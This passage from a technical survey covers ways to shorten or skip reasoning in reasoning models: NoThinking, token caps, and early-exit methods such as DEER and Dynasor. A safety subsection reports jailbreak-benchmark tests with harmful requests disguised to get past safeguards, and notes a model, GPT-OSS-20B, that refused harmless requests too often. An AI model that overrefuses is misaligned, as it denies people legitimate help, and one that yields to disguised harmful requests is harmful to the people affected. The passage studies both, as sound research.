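NoThinking cut token use by between 71% and 85% on every benchmark, but the accuracy loss ranged from 5 points on GSM8K to 28 on AIME. The title of Ma and colleagues' paper therefore holds in a limited sense, since a reasoning model keeps much of its ability when it goes straight to the solution. On a tight budget, skipping the thinking is often the better use of tokens. With a larger budget, a single attempt at a hard problem is usually better with thinking. This makes it attractive to decide whether to think before starting each question, which *The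 Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) treats as a harder version of early exit.

### Thinking that resumes in the answer

Some of NoThinking's success comes from models that still reason at length. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues found that after the dummy sentence, a model often went back to reasoning in the visible answer, with phrases like "wait" or "try another method". This happened in 42.6% of responses on AIME 2024 but only 9.4% on MATH-500, the easiest of their four benchmarks.

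With 256 samples per question, the two modes scored nearly the same, averaging 86.4% for thinking and 84.98% for NoThinking. When the researchers excluded responses that had resumed thinking, the NoThinking average fell to 74.98%, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 73.33% to 46.66%. Part of that drop occurs because removing responses leaves fewer chances to be right, especially on the hardest questions. But it also suggests that NoThinking's high pass@k scores partly reflect ordinary thinking done outside the thinking block.

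Resuming is not always useful. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was asked what shape the equation z = c describes in cylindrical coordinates, it correctly answered "plane", then wrote "Wait, I need to recalibrate my approach" and worked through the question again, reaching the same answer.

The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) attributes the difference to training. In the studies it cites, models trained by reinforcement learning often reason even when told to skip it, while models trained on worked examples consistently comply. The model in the cylindrical-coordinates case is an exception, because it was trained on examples but reasoned anyway.

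Models with an official thinking switch have the same problem. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) describes Qwen3-8B leaving its thinking block empty on an AIME problem and then writing "wait" in the middle of its answer. Further training can make this more common. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) attributes much of the accuracy that models gain from reinforcement learning in no-thinking mode to thinking that has leaked into that mode. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) mentions an earlier training method whose "no-thinking" responses ended up nearly as long as its thinking ones. An empty block is therefore poor evidence that a model has not reasoned, and comparisons need to include the tokens in the answer too.

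### An empty block is not always the official off mode

Many models' official off mode also uses an empty thinking block, but their developers trained them to answer directly from that prompt, as *HyperThink* (2026) explains for its Qwen models. The R1 models that Ma and colleagues used had no such mode, so NoThinking gave them a prompt they had not been trained for.

On newer models, an empty thinking block can give different results from the official off mode. *S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of decisions about images, video and audio, compared the off mode with the thinking prompt followed by an empty block. The two prompts are identical for the Qwen3.5 models. For Qwen3.8-27B, the thinking prompt has an extra line that sets the reasoning effort, and for Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma it has a flag that turns thinking on. The models whose prompts differ were 2.0 to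 6.4 points less accurate with the empty block than with thinking officially off.

The loss probably comes from the mismatch between a prompt that calls for thinking and a block that contains none. But Lin and colleagues read the model's choice immediately after the block, whereas NoThinking lets the model write a solution first, which might make up some of the loss. If a model has an official mode that turns thinking off, that mode is safer to use than NoThinking.

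### Does skipping the thinking make answers safer?

Two months before NoThinking appeared, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, had tested how an empty thinking block affects safety. They gave six distilled R1 models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, 310 harmful requests from StrongReject and 250 from WildJailbreak, whose requests are disguised to get past a model's safeguards. They compared normal thinking with an empty block ("ZeroThink"), a one-sentence thought that the question needs little thinking ("LessThink"), and forced continuation with "Wait" until the model had tried to stop 10 times or reached 10,000 tokens ("MoreThink"). The model Llama-Guard classified the responses as safe or unsafe, and its labels matched human labels on 88.2% of the 272 responses checked.

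Averaged over the six models, the shares of safe responses were:

| Setting | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Normal thinking | 41.8% | 54.4% |
| ZeroThink | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| LessThink | 93.7% | 78.6% |
| MoreThink | 61.8% | 59.2% |

Every model gave its safest responses when it skipped thinking. Forcing longer thinking also made every model safer than its default, so safety did not simply decline with length, though the smallest gain on WildJailbreak was only 1.6 points, or four requests. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an empty thinking block leaves the model with its trained tendency to refuse, while long thinking gives it time to reconsider.

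Some of the improvement comes from the judge scoring the thinking as well as the answer, since an empty thinking block can't contain anything harmful. In a breakdown that also included the full-size R1, 22.4% of StrongReject responses had unsafe thinking but a safe answer. Counting answers alone, 63.5% were safe, much better than the joint score but still far below ZeroThink's.

Newer tests on models with an official switch for thinking show smaller and less consistent effects. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared four Qwen3 models with thinking on and off and judged the answers separately. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, the smallest increase, and by 9.1 points in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the largest. The smallest increase narrowly missed statistical significance. *SafeRBench* (2025)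 found that thinking made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but the mid-sized ones safer.

SafeChain's two test sets contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) also counted how often models refused harmless requests. With thinking on, none of its four models consistently improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three tended to comply too readily, while GPT-OSS-20B shifted towards refusing too much.

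## Fixed caps and stopping when the answer has settled, 2025 to 2026

Skipping the thinking block is the most drastic limit on thinking. A hard cap is milder, but someone has to choose its size, and 2026 tests show that the right size depends on both the model and the question.

### The same cap on two versions of one model

In *ThinkBit*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) tested whether compressed models, which store each weight in two or three bits instead of sixteen, fail because they reason badly or because they never finish. They used budget forcing to make the models answer at a series of caps. The table shows MATH-500 scores for Qwen3-1.7B at full precision and for Q2_K, a published compressed version less than a quarter of the size.

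| Thinking cap, in tokens | Full precision | Q2_K |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 41.4% |
| 2,000 | 77.0% | 41.8% |
| 4,000 | 82.4% | 43.2% |
| 8,000 | 86.0% | 40.4% |
| 16,000 | 90.0% | 41.4% |
| None (32,000 tokens of output) | 90.2% | 27.8% |

The full-precision model gained 16 points as the cap rose from 1,000 tokens to 16,000. Q2_K gained nothing over that range and lost almost 14 points when the cap was removed, because many of its runs never reached an answer. A 1,000-token cap would therefore help Q2_K but badly damage the full-precision model.

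How much a cap helps depends on how the model picks its tokens. These scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token and can easily fall into a loop. When Sukthanker and Cameron sampled tokens at random instead, Q2_K scored 41.9% with no cap, but 44% of its runs still didn't finish, so a cap might still have recovered some answers.

### Code that never gets written

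Unfinished thinking is a bigger problem in programming, since the answer itself can be long. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang tested seven open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of programming tasks, capping each run at 32,000 output tokens. On several combinations of model and task set, more than half of the runs used all their tokens on thinking and produced no code.

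Of the runs that ended this way, 94% contained a loop. The researchers counted a loop only if the same text recurred at least three times and filled at least 2,000 characters. Length alone was a less reliable sign of looping, as 22% of the runs that spent more than half of the limit on thinking contained no loop. This study also used greedy decoding, so loops may be less common in ordinary use.

The researchers tried three remedies. Turning thinking off guaranteed an answer and, on simpler tasks, was often as accurate as leaving it on. On harder problems it could be much less accurate. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B scored 25 points lower on LiveCodeBench and 30 points lower on CodeContests, another set of competition problems.

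Prompts asking for less reasoning had different effects on different models. Telling Qwen3-8B to consider a few key aspects of the program, instead of reasoning step by step, cut its rate of unfinished runs from 21.4% to 3.6% at similar accuracy. The same prompt and a plain request for brevity lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 points, though that model had rarely run out of tokens without them. For OpenReason-7B, an NVIDIA model, every prompt the researchers tried made unfinished runs more common.

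Forcing the transition to an answer worked more reliably. With a well-chosen cap, NVIDIA's CodeReason-7B gained almost 20 points over its uncapped score, and three other models prone to running out of tokens or looping also improved. But OpenReason-7B did best with a cap of zero, while the larger Qwen models kept improving on hard problems as the cap rose. The researchers picked each model's best cap after seeing the results, so a developer choosing one in advance should expect smaller gains.

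A model can also do worse with more thinking even when it finishes. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. Claude models became more distracted by these details the longer they reasoned, while OpenAI's o-series models resisted them but relied too heavily on familiar ways of framing a problem.

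### DEER: stopping when a trial answer looks confident

A single cap may not suit every question, so early exit instead monitors the reasoning and stops it when the answer seems ready. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) first tested how much this could help by cutting a 14-billion-parameter model's thinking at various points and making it answer. About 75% of AIME 2024 questions had at least one early stopping point that gave the right answer, and 36.7% had one in the first half of the thinking. The best point varied widely between questions.

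Their method, DEER, looks for that point while the model runs. The model thinks until it writes a word that often marks a change of direction, usually "Wait". DEER then replaces the word with a prompt for a final answer and measures the model's confidence in the trial answer it gives. If the confidence is above a threshold, DEER closes the thinking block and the model writes its solution. Otherwise, DEER discards the trial answer and the model resumes thinking where it paused.

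In the first version of the paper, confidence is the arithmetic mean of the highest next-token probability at each of the *n* positions in the trial answer:

C = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Suppose a trial answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.80. Their mean is 0.92, below a threshold of 0.95, so the model keeps thinking. In a long answer, however, the mean can hide an uncertain token. Nine tokens at 1.00 and one at 0.60 average 0.96, which passes the threshold even if the uncertain token is the one that matters. Yang and colleagues noticed this in code, where so many tokens are predictable that the uncertain ones barely lower the mean.

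They tested DEER on four distilled R1 models. The accuracies below are averages over MATH-500, AMC 2023, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2024.

| Model size | Accuracy, normal thinking | Accuracy, DEER | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 70.5% | 74.6% | 37% |
| 14 billion | 67.6% | 69.3% | 43% |
| 7 billion | 51.9% | 57.6% | 30% |
| 1.5 billion | 34.1% | 36.9% | 31% |

The lengths are in words, not tokens, but the savings are large either way. The accuracy gains are less certain. The 14-billion-parameter model's ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three questions, and the same model lost two on AMC 2023. The baseline also looks weak in places. The smallest model scored 5.6% on GPQA Diamond with normal thinking, though guessing among four options would give about 25%. Many of its runs probably produced no usable answer within the 16,384-token limit. If so, part of DEER's benefit is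 getting answers from runs that would otherwise have none, which a hard cap also does. In one of the paper's examples, the model found the right answer with normal thinking, began checking it and never stopped.

Checking less often made DEER more accurate but less effective at reducing length. When the program paused at "Alternatively" instead of "Wait", the 14-billion-parameter model reasoned for longer before each check. Its average accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.6%, while the reduction in length shrank from 43% to 31%. A later version of the paper, published by Yang and colleagues in 2026, covers 11 models and 10 benchmarks and reports average length reductions of 19.1% to 80.1% and accuracy gains of 0.3% to 5.0%.

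### When trial answers agree

Dynasor, another early-exit method, relies on agreement between trial answers instead of confidence. It prompts the model for a trial answer at fixed intervals and stops when several in a row match. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the number as three. This resembles taking a vote over several chains, but the trial answers aren't independent. Each comes from a slightly longer piece of the same reasoning, so an early mistake can produce the same wrong answer many times.

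Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested how much this matters. They saved one complete run per problem, then drew trial answers from the saved text, typically every 64 tokens, so that asking for an answer could not disturb the reasoning. This let them replay 3,520 agreement rules on the same runs, which came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on three sets of mathematics problems. No rule met any of the three standards they had set in advance for combining accuracy with savings. DEER, tested in the same way, met all three.

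At equal token savings, DEER lost much less accuracy than the best agreement rule. With 28% fewer tokens, DEER lost 0.5 percentage points and the agreement rule lost 6.0. With 33% fewer, the losses were 2.0 and 8.3 points. These savings account for the tokens spent on trial answers, which earlier studies often didn't count.

On one MATH-500 problem, the model gave the wrong answer, 37, in ten successive trials. A rule requiring three matching answers would have stopped it at token 256, but the full run reached the correct answer, 46. Mo and colleagues argue that early trial answers are often placeholders, because the model has to write something when asked, whether or not it has worked anything out. When they worded the request in two different ways at the same point, the two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a run and 16% in the final third.

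Requiring more matching answers reduced the share of stops on answers that the model would later have changed, but did not eliminate them, and it saved fewer tokens. A rule that required twelve matches saved 32% of the tokens, but about one in nine of its stops was on an answer that changed in the full run. Of these 216 stops, 155 kept a wrong answer that the full run would have corrected, 16 kept a right answer that the full run would have replaced with a wrong one, and 45 kept a wrong answer that the full run would have replaced with another wrong one. With 24 matches required, such stops fell to 7% of the total, and the saving fell to 13%.

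In these runs, models corrected a wrong answer almost ten times as often as they overthought and abandoned a right one. An early-exit rule that can't distinguish the two will therefore usually do harm when it stops a model from changing its answer.

### Entropy after a temporary end to thinking

A third signal avoids drawing a whole answer. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, had a program add an end-of-thinking marker temporarily after each paragraph of reasoning and look at the probabilities for the next token only. From these it computes the entropy:

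H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With two equally likely tokens the entropy is 0.69, and with probabilities of 99% and 1% it is 0.06. The program then removes the marker and the thinking continues. Each reading takes about as much compute as generating one extra token.

The program stops the thinking when the entropy has stopped moving. To judge this, it keeps a running mean *M* and a running variance *V*, and updates both with each new reading *H*:

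M ← (1 − α)M + αH

V ← (1 − α)V + α(H − M)²

Wang and colleagues found that α = 0.2, which gives most of the weight to roughly the last five readings, worked well for most problems. The program ends the thinking when *V*, corrected for its starting value, falls below a chosen threshold. Easy questions tend to reach that point sooner than hard ones. The rule does not require low entropy, so it can also stop a model that is still uncertain between two answers and has made no progress for a while. This saves tokens on questions the model would not solve, but it can also end the thinking just before the model finds the answer.

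On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the method cut token use by 12% to 22% without lowering accuracy. Wang and colleagues do not prove that the entropy of one token should track whether the answer is ready. They offer possible explanations and report that, in their data, accuracy tended to level off at about the same point as the entropy.

### Confidence in wrong answers

DEER assumes that a model is less confident when its reasoning is incomplete or wrong. Xiang and colleagues found that this assumption often fails on the Qwen3 models. For this reason, DEER already requires Qwen3 models to also produce the end-of-thinking marker themselves after giving a trial answer. When Xiang and colleagues removed that condition and relied on confidence alone, accuracy on MATH-500 fell. When they used only the marker condition, accuracy was higher than with confidence alone.

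Even with both conditions, DEER reduced accuracy somewhat. Xiang and colleagues compared it with normal thinking and with their own method, DTSR. At a turning point, DTSR gives the same model the question and the reasoning so far in a separate prompt, and the model scores out of 100 whether the reasoning is sufficient. DTSR stops the reasoning only if the score is 100. The table shows averages across five mathematics and science benchmarks.

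| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, DEER | Accuracy, DTSR | Tokens, normal | Tokens, DEER | Tokens, DTSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 79.3% | 81.0% | 6,510 | 4,532 | 4,428 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4% | 83.0% | 84.8% | 5,761 | 4,367 | 3,748 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 84.6% | 5,638 | 4,318 | 4,010 |

On these Qwen3 models, DEER still saved 23% to 30% of the tokens, but it lost 1.4 to 2.6 points of accuracy, whereas it had gained accuracy in the original R1 tests. Overconfidence is one likely reason. Another is that the Qwen3 models started from much higher scores, which left fewer failed runs for DEER to fix. DTSR did better here, though the comparison and settings were chosen for DTSR's own paper.

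In the same study, DEER shortened responses on MATH-500 by 42% but raised average latency from 3.1 to 4.2 seconds. Xiang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to an implementation that waits for every response in a batch before checking any of them. In their own test, without a specialised serving system, Yang and colleagues had measured latency reductions of 43% to 47%.

### Models that carry on after the marker

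Even when the program chooses a good moment to exit, the model may keep reasoning. Yang and colleagues noticed that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, didn't reliably stop when DEER closed its thinking block. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, measured how often models keep reasoning in the answer and then produce a second end-of-thinking marker. Averaged over five benchmarks, this happened in 33.9% of QwQ-32B's responses with DEER and 22.8% with Dynasor. The rates were 16.3% and 28.4% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and below 3% for Qwen3-14B and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model. Answers with a second marker were usually more than twice as long as the others, so some of the thinking had moved into the answer.

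The risk was highest where the early exit seemed to save the most thinking. On MATH-500, the 14-billion-parameter R1 model produced a second marker about 40% of the time when DEER had cut at least 90% of the thinking, but never when the model had ended its thinking on its own.

Koh and colleagues reduced the problem by making the model pay more attention to the inserted marker as it wrote its answer. On the 99 MATH-500 questions where the R1 model had resumed thinking, this halved the length of the answers but lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%, apparently because the extra reasoning had been correcting errors caused by exiting too early. Accuracy on the other 401 questions rose by about three points, so the overall score barely changed.

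### Deciding before any thinking

Choosing between normal thinking and NoThinking before the model starts uses the least computation, but it is also when a program has the least information. *The Zero-Step Thinking* compares nine ways of making this choice, several borrowed from early exit, including DEER's confidence score. Asking the model in a prompt which mode a question needed often failed. Methods that used the model's internal signals, such as its token probabilities, generally did better but were unstable. This fits Mo and colleagues' finding that early trial answers depended heavily on how they worded the request. A program that waits until the model has started thinking can use some of its reasoning to decide, even if it judges that reasoning imperfectly.

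All of these methods work on an existing model and require setting at most a threshold. *TERMINATOR* (2026) instead describes a trained predictor of when to stop. The predictor was trained on reasoning cut off where the model's final answer first appears, and it reduced latency by more than half.

### What commercial models let developers control

Most early-exit methods need token probabilities, or at least the ability to insert text while the model is thinking. Companies rarely offer either for their reasoning models. Wang and colleagues partly got around this by having a 4-billion-parameter model on a local computer read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking as it appeared and compute the entropy itself. This works only if the company shows the thinking.

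The controls that companies do offer have become less exact. OpenAI's reasoning models and Anthropic's newer Claude models take an effort setting. Google let developers set a thinking budget in tokens for Gemini 2.5, then introduced thinking levels with Gemini 3 in November 2025. A level raises or lowers the overall amount of thinking, and the model decides how much to do for each question. This avoids applying one cap to every question, but developers then depend on how well the company has trained the model to stop.
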